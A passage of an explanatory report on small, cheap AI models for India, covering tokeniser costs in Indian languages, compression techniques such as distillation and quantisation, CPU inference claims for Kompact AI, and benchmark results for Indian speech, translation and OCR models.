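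Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, measured the effect on 2,009 professionally translated sentences. They divided the number of tokens in each Indian language by the number in English, on the same tokeniser. These are some of their ratios:

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 | Sarvam-1 | Sarvam-30B and 105B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 4.43 | 1.14 | 1.31 |
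| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 6.11 | 1.16 | 1.47 |
| Urdu | 4.36 | 1.66 | 3.16 | 7.41 | 1.53 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 9.73 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 8.93 | 11.78 | 1.81 |

The old claim that Hindi takes "five times" as many tokens as English was about right for GPT-4, but it is well out of date for GPT-4o's tokeniser, which OpenAI also uses for GPT-5. With that tokeniser, an average English sentence takes 26 tokens, and its translation takes about 41 in Hindi and 52 in Tamil. Odia still takes about five times as many tokens as English. These measurements come from three researchers at Havon AI, an Indian company that has built a rival tokeniser, so they have some interest in showing a problem. But they have published their code and counts, so anyone can repeat the measurement.

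Many people type Hindi on their phones in Latin letters and mix it with English. Such text has a ratio of only 1.28 on GPT-4o. Sarvam-1 does worse on it (1.49) than on Hindi in its own script, so testing only on formal Hindi could mislead a team building a chatbot.

The extra tokens have three drawbacks for users, the first of which is a higher price. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a support chatbot handling 100,000 conversations a month on GPT-4o would cost ₹56,640 in English, ₹89,145 in Hindi, about ₹112,000 in Tamil and ₹283,601 in Odia. The choice of model can affect the price more than the language does. On Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model, the Odia service would cost about ₹5,100, but they did not compare the quality of the answers.

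The second limit is delay. If a model generates 50 tokens a second, an answer that takes two seconds in English takes about three in Hindi and ten in Odia, not counting any network delay.

Finally, a model accepts only a limited number of tokens at once. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) estimates that, with a limit of 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o can accept only as much Bengali text as would take about 82,000 tokens in English. By the same reasoning, Arimbur and colleagues' ratio for Odia gives an equivalent of about 25,500 English tokens. A tutoring system in either language would have to drop earlier dialogue or worked examples sooner than one in English.

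Developers can fix much of this. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), an extended vocabulary cut the average from 3.77 to 2.29 tokens per word in Tamil and from 2.05 to 1.66 in Hindi. But using fewer tokens does not guarantee that they match the grammar of a word, which Ravindran and Narayanan had wanted. Arimbur and colleagues found that no tokeniser they tested placed more than 35% of its splits inside Hindi and Marathi words at a grammatical boundary. They did not test whether this makes a model's answers worse.

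### Languages with little text

India's constitution lists 22 languages, called scheduled languages, and a better tokeniser cannot supply text in them that does not exist or has not been digitised. Token counts hint at this shortage. Assamese and Bengali share a script, yet Sarvam-1 needs 2.77 times as many tokens for Assamese as for English and only 1.11 times as many for Bengali. Mizo, which is not a scheduled language, uses Latin letters but still needs about 1.8 to 2.1 times as many tokens as English on every tokeniser. Arimbur and colleagues link this to how little Mizo text is on the web.

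Even the test material has gaps. FLORES-200, the collection that Arimbur and colleagues used, lacks Bodo, Dogri and Konkani, which are all scheduled languages. Another set covers all 22 scheduled languages, but its owners restrict access. Without a shared test, an official buying a Dogri chatbot has little evidence of its quality beyond the supplier's claims.

A common rule of thumb for efficient training is about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so a model with 2 billion parameters needs 40 billion tokens and one with 100 billion needs 2 trillion. A language with one billion tokens of usable text has too little for either. Developers work around this by training on many languages together, so that a model can apply some of what it learns from Hindi to Dogri. The government's AIKosh platform held 7,541 datasets in February 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau, but that count does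 not measure how much usable text there is in each language.

### Which limits favour small models?

Small models have the clearest advantage where connections are poor, because they can run on the phone and keep working when the network fails. But someone with a basic handset would do better with an ordinary telephone call to a server, which can run a model of any size.

India's supply of computing power also favours small models. The country has enough subsidised chips to train small and medium models, but far too few to train frontier models. The low uptake of these chips suggests that a plan for many small models must also include finding organisations able to build and use them.

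A small model uses less electricity and water than a large one for any given task, but the effect on India's total use is uncertain. Cloud services and rules that require companies to store data in India also drive the growth in data centres, and a helpline that uses frugal AI wouldn't change either. Moving a request from a large model in an American data centre to a small one in Mumbai saves energy overall but adds to the load on Mumbai's grid.

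The number of tokens a model needs per word depends on its tokeniser rather than its size, but small models can still be at a disadvantage. Several small open-weight models that a frugal developer might start from handle Indian scripts badly. Odia takes 16.78 tokens per word on Llama-3.1-8B and 13.60 on Qwen3-8B, according to *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026). A larger vocabulary helps, but each entry needs its own parameters, which take up a larger share of a small model. Sarvam's 262,144 entries, at 2,048 parameters each, would take up 537 million parameters, over a quarter of a 2-billion-parameter model. In a 100-billion-parameter model, the same number of entries would take up only about 2%, even with four times as many parameters each.

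A shortage of text hurts models of every size. Small models need less text to train efficiently, but they also have less capacity to learn many languages at once, which is how developers make up for the shortage. Funding the collection and checking of text and speech would help both small and large models, and for languages such as Santali and Dogri, it should probably come before any decision about model size.

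## How are AI models made smaller and cheaper to run?

Developers usually build a good small model from a larger one, or from text that a larger one has written. They then cut the cost of each answer, in most systems by combining several techniques, most of which predate the current AI boom. Some of these techniques shrink the model, while others change how much of it a service uses for each question.

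### Distillation

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named distillation in 2015, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. In ordinary training, the penalty depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In distillation, a small model must also match the probabilities that a large model gives to all the other tokens.

Suppose a text begins "The farmers are waiting for the" and the next word is "rain". A large model gives "rain" a probability of 0.6, "monsoon" 0.3 and "bus" 0.1. A small model gives "rain" 0.6 as well, but has the other two the wrong way round. Ordinary training gives both models the same penalty, 0.51, and so misses the small model's mistake. Distillation adds a second penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

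KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*)

where *p* stands for the large model's probabilities and *q* for the small one's. It is zero if the two agree and 0.22 in this case, so training now pushes "monsoon" up and "bus" down. The full loss combines both penalties:

*L* = (1 − λ) · (−ln *q*(*y*)) + λ · *T*² · KL(*p_T* ‖ *q_T*)

Here *y* is the actual next token and λ sets the weight of the large model's predictions. The program divides both models' raw scores by *T*, the "temperature", before turning them into probabilities. A *T* above 1 makes unlikely tokens count for more, and the factor *T*² makes up for the weaker training signal that results.

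Running costs fall in proportion to the cut in parameters, but quality falls more on some tasks than on others. In 2025 DeepSeek took Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further on reasoning written by its own 671-billion-parameter model, R1. By DeepSeek's figures, the small model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 76% to 86%, matching a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. On a set of hard science questions it stayed at about 61%, ten points behind the larger Qwen model. Training on reasoning seems to transfer well to small models, while storing factual knowledge takes parameters.

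DeepSeek used R1's written text rather than its probabilities. Developers have to do the same with most closed models, because their makers don't reveal the full probabilities. Microsoft also has large models write training data for its small Phi models, according to Shaastra's *When small is big* (2025).

Every version requires a large model that has already been trained, and the small model's low price doesn't include the cost of that training. The small model also tends to reproduce the large one's errors and gaps. Several makers of closed models forbid customers from training competing models on their output, so an Indian public programme would need an open-weight model with a suitable licence, or a large model of India's own.

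### Quantisation

Quantisation keeps all the parameters but stores each in fewer bits. A model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits (two bytes) each, 7 gigabytes at 8 bits and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, not counting working memory. Shaastra reports that the speech company CAMB.AI has 80-million-parameter models that take up about 300 megabytes on a phone. That is nearly four bytes per parameter, so 4-bit storage could in principle shrink them to about 40 megabytes.

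A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so the program has to round. It finds the largest parameter in a group and chooses a step size to fit. If the largest is 0.7 and the stored whole numbers run from −7 to 7, the step is 0.1, so a parameter of 0.33 is stored as 3 and read back as 0.3. A single unusually large parameter can make the rounding too coarse for the rest of the group. If the largest is 7, the step is 1, and 0.33 is read back as zero. Developers therefore use small groups, often of 32 parameters, each with its own step. Storing a 16-bit step for every group adds half a bit per parameter, which increases the 7-billion-parameter model from 3.5 to about 3.9 gigabytes.

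Elias Frantar and colleagues showed in *GPTQ* (2022) that more careful rounding could reduce a model with 175 billion parameters to 3 or 4 bits per parameter with little loss of accuracy.

Fewer bits also make a model faster, because the processor has to fetch all the parameters from memory for every token it generates. According to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), a typical CPU, the general-purpose processor in ordinary computers, can do about a trillion operations a second but fetch only about 50 gigabytes a second. It would need to do about 20 operations per byte fetched to use its full computing speed, but a 4-bit model requires only about four. At that memory speed, the 7-billion-parameter model could produce at most 3.6 tokens a second at 16 bits and 14 at 4 bits.

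Measurements fit this reasoning fairly well. In Leaseweb's *AMD EPYC LLM Inference Benchmark* (2026), the distilled 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model produced 8.1 tokens a second at 16 bits and 27.8 at 4 bits on the same CPU server.

Compressing a model to 8 bits loses almost no quality. AMD (2026) found that an 8-bit version of Mixtral, a French open-weight model, was within about 0.1% of the 16-bit version on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Compressing to 4 bits loses some quality. Hostinger's *We benchmarked 34 CPU-only SLM configurations* reports a relatively small drop in reasoning and a large gain in speed for a model with 0.8 billion parameters, and it recommends only compressed models. AMD sells processors and Hostinger sells hosting, so both benefit if CPUs look capable. An average such as perplexity can also miss damage to rarer skills, possibly including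 less common languages.

Quantisation reduces the memory each parameter takes, so a frugal model does not necessarily have few parameters. The same 14 gigabytes can hold 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each or 28 billion at 4 bits. Tim Dettmers and Luke Zettlemoyer found in *The case for 4-bit precision* (2023) that the larger model at 4 bits was usually more accurate, although it does four times as much arithmetic per token.

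A model's working memory grows with the conversation because the model stores intermediate results for each token so far, in what is called the KV cache. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B needs about 131 kilobytes per token, so twenty users with conversations of 8,000 tokens each would need 21 gigabytes, more than the 16 gigabytes for the model itself. A Tamil conversation that takes twice as many tokens as an English one needs twice as much cache memory.

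Developers can quantise the cache too. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* reports tests on Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese open-weight model. Storing the cache in 8 bits instead of 16 made each request slightly slower, but the same hardware could serve 64 requests at once. The 16-bit version ran out of memory after 32. Peak output rose by 41%, and the cost per token fell by roughly 30%.

### Pruning and mixtures of experts

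Pruning deletes the parameters that matter least. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla proposed a way to find them. They estimated that deleting a parameter *w* raises the model's error by about *hw*²/2, where *h* measures how sharply the error curves as *w* changes. So even a large parameter can be safe to delete if the error hardly depends on it.

Deleting parameters often saves less memory and time than the number deleted suggests. Setting half the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model to zero leaves 7 gigabytes of parameters at 16 bits each, plus nearly a gigabyte for a map of their positions. Most software also still multiplies by the zeros, so the model runs no faster. AbouElhamayed, Dotzel and colleagues (2025), in *SparAMX*, wrote code for recent Intel CPUs that skips this work and cuts the time per answer by a factor of 1.42, or about 30%.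 Deleting whole layers speeds up a model on any chip but does more harm, so developers usually follow it with distillation to repair the damage.

A mixture-of-experts model keeps all its parameters but uses only some of them for each token. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and colleagues described the idea in 1991, and Noam Shazeer and colleagues brought it to very large language models in 2017. Many layers of such a model contain parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token. The layer runs only the few highest-scoring experts and adds their outputs, weighted by the scores. Despite their name, experts rarely correspond to a subject such as law or farming.

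OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion parameters and uses about 3.6 billion of them per token, according to Intel. It needs about a sixth of the arithmetic of an ordinary model of the same size, but the computer must still hold all 21 billion parameters in memory, which takes at least 10.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each. In Leaseweb's test, it ran about as fast as the 4-bit model with 8 billion parameters. Such a model is usually better than an ordinary one with 3.6 billion parameters but worse than one with 21 billion.

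This design suits old computers with plenty of memory. In *Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon*, Findley (2026) describes running a Google model on a 2013 storage server that was worth under $300 and had no GPU. The model has 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active, and it produced about five tokens a second, roughly reading speed. The standard software would not start on chips that old, so Findley had Anthropic's Claude, a frontier model, adapt it after a free model had failed.

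### Fitting a model to one task

Fine-tuning adapts a general model to one task, but changing every parameter takes a lot of memory. The usual training method uses about 16 bytes per parameter to store the model, the corrections to it and their running averages, or about 112 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters.

Edward Hu and colleagues proposed a cheaper way in *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation. The parameters of a layer form a table of numbers, or matrix, *W*. LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

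*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it holds 16.8 million parameters. If *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096, together they hold 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. Only *A* and *B* need training, so training takes little more memory than the model itself, and with a 4-bit model it can fit on a single modest GPU.

LoRA makes training cheaper but leaves the cost of each answer unchanged. It also lets one copy of the model serve many departments, each with its own small file of additions for crop advice, pensions or land records. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but fell behind when the data exceeded what the thin matrices could hold. Eight columns are probably enough for a model to learn the style of a pension office, but far too few for it to learn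 a language such as Santali.

Facts that change often are better kept outside the model. Retrieval-augmented generation, which Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives the model these facts along with the question. Ravindran and Narayanan recommended it for small models. To find the right passages, a program converts each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It then converts the question in the same way and picks the closest matches. When a subsidy rule changes, an official can replace the document without retraining the model.

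However, the search can fail, and the model can misuse what the search finds. If the search finds the right passage for 90% of questions and the model answers 95% of those correctly, the system reliably gets only about 86% right. A small model given an outdated circular will usually repeat the outdated rule.

Retrieval also makes the prompt longer, which slows CPUs in particular. *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025) explains that a processor can work on all the tokens of a prompt at once, so arithmetic rather than memory limits its speed at this stage. *DualPace* (2026) compares the main calculations of Llama 3.1 8B on a 12-core Intel server chip and an Nvidia gaming GPU. The CPU was nearly a hundred times slower with its older instructions and roughly ten times slower with Intel's newer matrix-multiplication unit.

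On Leaseweb's server, 4-bit models took 3.6 to 4.8 seconds to start answering a 512-token prompt. At that rate, adding three retrieved 400-token passages would add eight to eleven seconds, far too long for a telephone helpline. Better software reduces this delay, and AMD advertises that prompt processing can be up to 4.5 times faster on its own chips.

### Routing

A service can also keep a large model and use it less. In the simplest arrangement, a small model answers every question first, a test judges whether the answer is good enough, and the system passes the doubtful cases to a large model. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou popularised such cascades in *FrugalGPT* (2023). If *c_s* is the cost of an answer from the small model, *c_l* the cost of one from the large model and *p* the share of questions passed on, the expected cost per question is

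*c_s* + *p* · *c_l*

With *c_s* = 1, *c_l* = 20 and *p* = 0.2, this comes to 5, compared with 20 for sending everything to the large model. The large model accounts for 4 of the 5. Halving the price of the small model would save 0.5, while halving the share passed on would save 2, so it is worth spending more on a better small model or a better test.

The test determines whether the saving is real. Suppose the small model gets 80% of questions right and the large model gets them all right, which is a generous assumption.

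| How the system picks questions for the large model | Share passed on | Cost per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never uses the large model | 0% | 1 | 80% |
| It picks exactly the wrong answers | 20% | 5 | 100% |
| It catches three in four wrong answers and flags one in ten right ones | 23% | 5.6 | 95% |
| It picks at random | 20% | 5 | 84% |
| It catches every wrong answer but also flags most right ones | 70% | 15 | 100% |

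The random test costs the same as the perfect one, so a department that checked only its bills would not notice that 16% of its answers were wrong. An over-cautious test gives good answers but loses most of the saving. If more than 95% of questions go on to the large model, the cascade costs more than using the large model alone.

Common tests check the probability the small model assigned to its answer, or whether its answers agree when it is asked the same question several times. Both fail when the model is confidently wrong. Kamakoti complained to StratNews Global that earlier language models had given wrong answers to questions from India's engineering entrance examination without saying "I don't know". Frontier models have improved greatly since then, but a cascade relies on the small model to detect its own errors, and small models have less knowledge to do this with. A confidence threshold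 set using English questions may also be wrong for Tamil ones.

A system can instead choose the model before generating an answer, so people with hard questions don't have to wait twice, but it must then choose based on the question alone. Hostinger suggests a model of 350 million parameters for this kind of sorting. In some cases a list of keywords is enough. A document system for India's military veterans' health scheme, described by Saxena in *Frugal AI solutions for India from IITK*, labels files mainly by keyword and so needs less machine learning.

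Shaastra reports that Pushpak Bhattacharyya of IIT Bombay has a more ambitious plan, in which many small models, each built for one domain, task and language, would pass questions to one another and together "give an impression of a large foundation model". This should work for questions that clearly fall within one model's specialty. But a farmer who asks whether a failed crop affects a loan repayment needs both a farming model and a lending model, and something has to combine their answers.

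### Kompact AI

IIT Madras has backed a different approach, running existing models on CPUs instead of GPUs. Ziroh Labs, a startup that grew out of encryption research, unveiled Kompact AI at the university on 9 April 2025. The platform runs other people's models, as the company's chief executive, Hrishikesh Dewan, stressed in Geekflare's *You Don’t Need a GPU for Everything, Says Ziroh Labs CEO*. The company says it has rewritten the underlying calculations to suit CPUs, but it keeps the methods secret.

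At the launch, IIT Madras (2025) announced that Ziroh Labs had optimised 17 models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, and that the platform handled models with fewer than 50 billion parameters. IIT Madras claimed at least three times the performance of the best existing CPU software with no loss of quality. The demonstration used Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 on a laptop with an Intel Xeon processor, according to ForkLog's *Indian Startup Develops System for Running AI Models on CPUs*.

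The threefold figure comes from IIT Madras's side of the partnership. Madhusudhanan B, a consultant at the university's technology foundation, said in Outlook Business' *How IIT Madras, Ziroh Labs Are Ditching Expensive GPUs* that IIT Madras had compared Kompact AI with llama.cpp, a free program widely used to run models on CPUs. The evidence for the cost claim is weaker. In the same article, he called a 50% saving over GPUs "a fair baseline assumption", but Outlook Business' *Indian Start-Up Ziroh Labs Cuts AI Inferencing Costs by 50% Using CPUs* presented the saving as a result, with the benchmarks to follow "shortly".

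Ziroh Labs later made a much larger claim, telling DIGITIMES that Kompact AI produced 164 tokens a second for a single user on Intel Xeon processors at full 16-bit precision, comparable to Nvidia's A100 GPU. It did not name the model, and the speed is hard to judge without knowing the model's size. A server with two of Intel's fifth-generation Xeons can read at most about 717 gigabytes a second from memory. At 164 tokens a second, that allows 4.4 gigabytes per token, or about 2.2 billion 16-bit parameters. A larger model could reach that speed only with another technique, such as a mixture of experts or a small model that drafts several tokens for the large one to check at once.

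Tests of other CPU software give an idea of what is normal. Lenovo Press' *Power Efficient LLM Inference with Intel Xeon 6 Processors* (2026) measured Llama 3.1 8B on newer Intel chips, and Multiverse Computing (2026), which sells compression software, ran a 70-billion-parameter model as a baseline.

| Source | Processor | Model | Tokens per second, single request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziroh Labs, in DIGITIMES | Intel Xeon | Not named, 16 bits | 164 |
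| Lenovo Press | Intel Xeon 6 | Llama 3.1 8B, 16 bits | Nearly 30 |
| Leaseweb | Two AMD EPYC 9334 | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3 8B, 4 bits | 27.8 |
| Findley | Two 2013 Intel Xeons | Gemma 4 26B (mixture of experts), 8 bits | 5.2 |
| Multiverse Computing | Intel Xeon 6 | Llama 3.3 70B, uncompressed | 2.0 |

No independent test of Kompact AI appears to be public. Ziroh Labs says Intel and AMD have tried it, but neither seems to have published results, and IIT Madras is a partner, so it is not independent. Within months of the launch, Hsiao reported doubts about its novelty in *India's Kompact AI promises GPU-free revolution, faces scrutiny over innovation claims*. A convincing test would name the model and the chip, and compare Kompact AI's speed and answers with those of llama.cpp on the same machine at the same precision.

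Some of the claims about quality are also doubtful. IIT Madras stated that quantisation and distillation "significantly reduce the model's output quality", but the results for 8-bit models seem to contradict this. DeepSeek's main models far exceed the 50-billion-parameter limit, so the version on Kompact AI's own list may well be distilled. Running a model at 16 bits on a CPU is not unusual either, since Lenovo did it with free software. Dewan told Geekflare that Llama sometimes scored higher on Kompact AI than in its makers' own tests. The same equations with the same parameters should give nearly the same answers, so chance or different test settings are likelier explanations.

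CPUs can serve small models to a modest number of people, so the basic idea is sound even if the numbers are not. Ziroh Labs now describes its aims that way. Co-founder Igneta D'Souza told Kumar that the company was not targeting models above 32 billion parameters or services with 10,000 simultaneous users, for which there was "no alternative but GPUs". Her examples of what it was targeting were a doctor's assistant, a school and a biscuit factory. She also said that a GPU version was coming and that the same techniques would make GPUs faster too. If so, the techniques would do little to close the gap between CPUs and GPUs.

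A GPU's advantage over a CPU grows with the number of users, because it can fetch the parameters once and use them for many requests together. CPUs can do this too, but they reach the limit of their computing capacity sooner. When 128 people used one of Lenovo Press's better servers at once, each waited about two seconds for the first token. A national helpline with 10,000 simultaneous callers would need about 80 such servers, not counting the capacity needed for models that convert speech to text and text to speech.

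## How well do small models work in Indian languages and public services?

Small specialised models now transcribe and translate Indian languages about as well as much larger general ones, and sometimes better. They do much worse when people ask them for facts or advice. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with known answers. Several people who write Indian benchmarks also build Indian models. There is much less evidence from working public services.

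### Which Indian models are small?

In September 2026, Bodhan AI, a centre at IIT Madras, released four models with AI4Bharat, each built for one task. According to Careers360, the speech recognition model covers 27 languages, the models for reading scanned text and generating speech cover 23 each, and the translation model covers 22. Sarvam's models range from small specialised ones to large general ones. BharatGen, a government-funded consortium led by IIT Bombay, makes general models. The memory figures below assume 4 bits per parameter and exclude working memory.

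| Model | Developer | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indic-Transcribe-core | Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat | 1.2 billion | 0.6 GB | Speech recognition |
| Param-1 | BharatGen | 2.9 billion | 1.5 GB | General text |
| Sarvam-Translate | Sarvam | 4 billion | 2 GB | Translation |
| Indic Translate | Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat | 7.9 billion | 4 GB | Translation |
| Param-2 | BharatGen | 17 billion | 8.5 GB | General text |
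| Sarvam-M | Sarvam | 24 billion | 12 GB | General text |
| Sarvam-30B | Sarvam | 30 billion | 15 GB | General text |
| Sarvam-105B | Sarvam | 105 billion | 53 GB | General text |

The first four models would fit on a good phone or an ordinary laptop. Sarvam-105B needs a server and is not small by any usual standard. The models in between count as small only for someone with a powerful computer.

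The specialist models needed far less new training data than the general models. Bodhan AI made Indic Translate by training Google's open-weight Gemma 4 E4B on about 29 billion tokens of translation data. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, 2026) reports that BharatGen used about 2.6 trillion tokens of Indian-language text for Param-2, roughly ninety times as much. Bodhan AI also built its speech recogniser on a foreign model, NVIDIA's Canary, and trained it on 1.3 million hours of audio, according to Analytics Vidhya's *Bodhan AI Releases Four Indic Models for OCR, Translation and Speech*.

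BharatGen's models are hard to rank against other Indian models. The published results for its Param-1 model are from tests of Indian culture and exam knowledge, while those for Sarvam-105B are from a test of chat quality. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found little overlap between the tests that Indian developers use, and no common standard.

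Chariot-1 is harder still to judge, because its launch announcement gave the developer's own relative figures but no parameter count or benchmark score. The IT ministry launched it on 26 November 2026, and Prokerala's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes a language model and a speech generator, both trained from scratch in India. Its developers map 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto 350 shared letters, so that what the model learns in one language can carry over to another. They report a gain of 5% to 8% in Indian languages with the same amount of computing. They also train three sizes of the model together, for data centres, laptops and phones, and report a 62% improvement in training speed over training each size separately.

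### Speech recognition

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words the system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. If a caller says ten words and the system gets one wrong and leaves out another, the rate is 20%. The rate can exceed 100% if the system adds enough words. Many Indian words, especially those borrowed from English, have several accepted spellings, and the tests described here accept any of them.

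Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *Voice of India*, tested 14 systems on 536 hours of unscripted telephone conversations in 15 languages, with more than 36,000 speakers. These are some of the error rates, in per cent:

| Language | Sarvam Audio | Indic Conformer | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o Transcribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 5.0 | 8.2 | 6.0 | 33.9 |
| Bengali | 6.1 | 10.7 | 8.5 | 44.9 |
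| Tamil | 14.2 | 19.9 | 15.7 | 64.2 |
| Odia | 14.0 | 14.4 | 20.9 | 72.5 |
| Maithili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Bhojpuri | 20.9 | 35.4 | 18.4 | 49.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 13.9 | 19.0 | 16.4 | 65.0 |

Sarvam built Sarvam Audio on a 3-billion-parameter model. It had the lowest error rate in 12 of the 15 languages and was a tenth of a point behind the lowest in Maithili. Gemini 3 Pro is presumably far larger, though Google does not disclose its size. Gemini came fairly close overall and did best in Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi, which have little recorded speech to train on.

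Indic Conformer, AI4Bharat's older recogniser, beat Gemini only in Assamese, Odia, Urdu and Maithili, the same four languages for which the researchers used it to draft the reference transcripts. This may have helped its results. The researchers may have picked it for those languages because it was already good at them, but any of its mistakes that survived several rounds of human correction would still count in its favour.

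Bodhan AI reports an average error of 8.7% for its *Indic-Transcribe-core* on the same benchmark, with 3.5% in Hindi and 9.0% in Tamil. But its results for other systems differ from the original ones. It gives Gemini 3 Pro an error of 21.1% instead of 16.4%, and ranks it behind Indic Conformer instead of ahead. Bodhan AI probably used different recordings or settings, so its 8.7% should not be compared directly with Sarvam Audio's 13.9%. Chariot claims that its recogniser was more accurate than every rival it tested in ten languages, according to Odisha Diary's *Homegrown AI lab Chariot’s new speech model outperforms Google, ElevenLabs* (2026).

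Noise greatly reduces the accuracy of all these systems. Bhogale, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Vimarsha*, tested speech recognisers on recordings made under controlled conditions and on clips from public internet videos, in all 22 scheduled languages. The best two systems, Indic Conformer and Sarvam's Saaras, had average error rates of about 10% to 15% on the controlled recordings and 27% to 34% on the video clips. The researchers deliberately chose difficult clips, partly by selecting ones on which three recognisers disagreed, so the video test is closer to a stress test than to an ordinary phone call. Some of the researchers work at Sarvam, and the rest at IIT Madras.

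The same team found large differences within a single language. Indic Conformer got 18% of words wrong in Hassan, in southern Karnataka, and 55% in Koppal, in the north of the state, though Kannada is the main language of both districts. Error rates are also high for migrants. In the telephone test, they were 55% to 65% for Chhattisgarhi speakers living in Tamil Nadu.

For a helpline, the chance of getting the whole question right matters more than the error rate per word. If word errors were independent, a recogniser with a 5% error rate would get every word of a ten-word Hindi question right 60% of the time, and one with a 14.2% rate would do so for a Tamil question only 22% of the time. Errors tend to cluster and many are harmless, so the real figures are probably better. However, recognisers also do worse on very short utterances, such as the one-word answers callers often give. Bodhan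 AI warns that its model often mistakes Bhojpuri, Maithili and Urdu for Hindi when it has to identify the language, so a service using it should ask callers to choose their language.

### Translation and scanned text

NVIDIA and AI4Bharat compared translation systems before producing a large set of training text. They scored each one with chrF++, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short runs of characters and words a translation shares with a human one. These are scores for translation from English:

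| Language | IndicTrans2 (1 billion parameters) | Sarvam-Translate (4 billion) | Gemma 4 (31 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 58.1 | 57.3 | 55.5 |
| Tamil | 56.5 | 53.8 | 51.0 |
| Odia | 47.5 | 50.4 | 44.8 |
| Bodo | 44.0 | 45.0 | 19.5 |
| Santali | 27.8 | 32.0 | 21.6 |

AI4Bharat's IndicTrans2 scores higher than a general model thirty-one times its size in every row. The gap is widest in Bodo, probably because the general model was trained on little Bodo text. This is the best result for the case for frugal AI in any of these tests. But chrF++ penalises good translations that use different words from the reference, and the test uses single sentences. For its own work on whole documents, the team chose Gemma for the twelve languages with the most text and Bodhan AI's smaller model for eight others.

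The small models also have different strengths. Bodhan AI's *Indic Translate* reports that the older and smaller IndicTrans2 still scores higher on sentences in most languages, and in 21 of 22 when translating into English. Indic Translate does better on long documents, which matter more to a government office. Bodhan AI had two large language models grade Indic Translate's versions of 500 documents. A translation passed if it scored at least 75 out of 100 and kept both meaning and formatting intact. One model passed 63% of the translations and the other 38%, compared with 30% and 16% for Sarvam-Translate. Even at the higher pass rate, more than a third of the documents would need repair before an office could publish them.

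Human judges seem to rate translations more harshly than AI judges do. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave Indic Translate's Manipuri sentences 4.7 out of 5 for preserving meaning. When people compared the previous release of Indic Translate with Sarvam-Translate, they called both translations poor for 43 of 100 Manipuri sentences. The two evaluations used different releases and questions, but a department should be wary of buying a translation system based only on an AI judge's ratings.

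Results for scanned text vary even more by script. In *IndicVisionBench* (2025), Meta's large open-weight Llama 4 got 27% of words wrong in Hindi, 39% in Tamil and 87% in Malayalam, and in Odia it made as many errors as there were words. It got only 8% of Tamil characters wrong, but a single wrong character can make a long word, or a name on a land record, incorrect. Chitrarth-1, a smaller general vision model from the Indian company Krutrim, did worse in Hindi, getting 99% of words wrong.

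A specialist OCR model could read Odia or Malayalam much better than Llama 4. *Designing Production-Scale OCR for India* (2026) describes one attempt, Chitrapathak. Its developers trained it on over 7 million pages of printed books and used the output of Google's commercial OCR service as the correct readings, so the training data included that service's errors.

### Knowledge, reasoning and advice

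A model that answers a farmer's question has to know or find the facts, reason about them and follow instructions. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat tested ten open-weight models on these skills in Indian languages. The table gives percentages, except in the last two rows, which give scores out of 100. Gemma 4 26B is the mixture-of-experts model that Findley ran on a 2013 server.

| Test | Sarvam-30B | Sarvam-105B | Gemma 4 26B | Gemma 4 31B |
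|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions exactly | 45.5 | 82.9 | 83.3 | 85.0 |
| Questions from Indian exams | 74.7 | 84.4 | 85.6 | 87.6 |
| Mathematics problems | 95.5 | 96.5 | 97.3 | 97.8 |
| Physics for engineering entrance | 63.5 | 66.6 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Graduate-level science | 59.7 | 72.5 | 79.8 | 84.4 |
| Short facts about India | 36.6 | 51.2 | 57.6 | 61.8 |
| Usefulness in chat | 63.1 | 83.0 | 72.1 | 77.6 |

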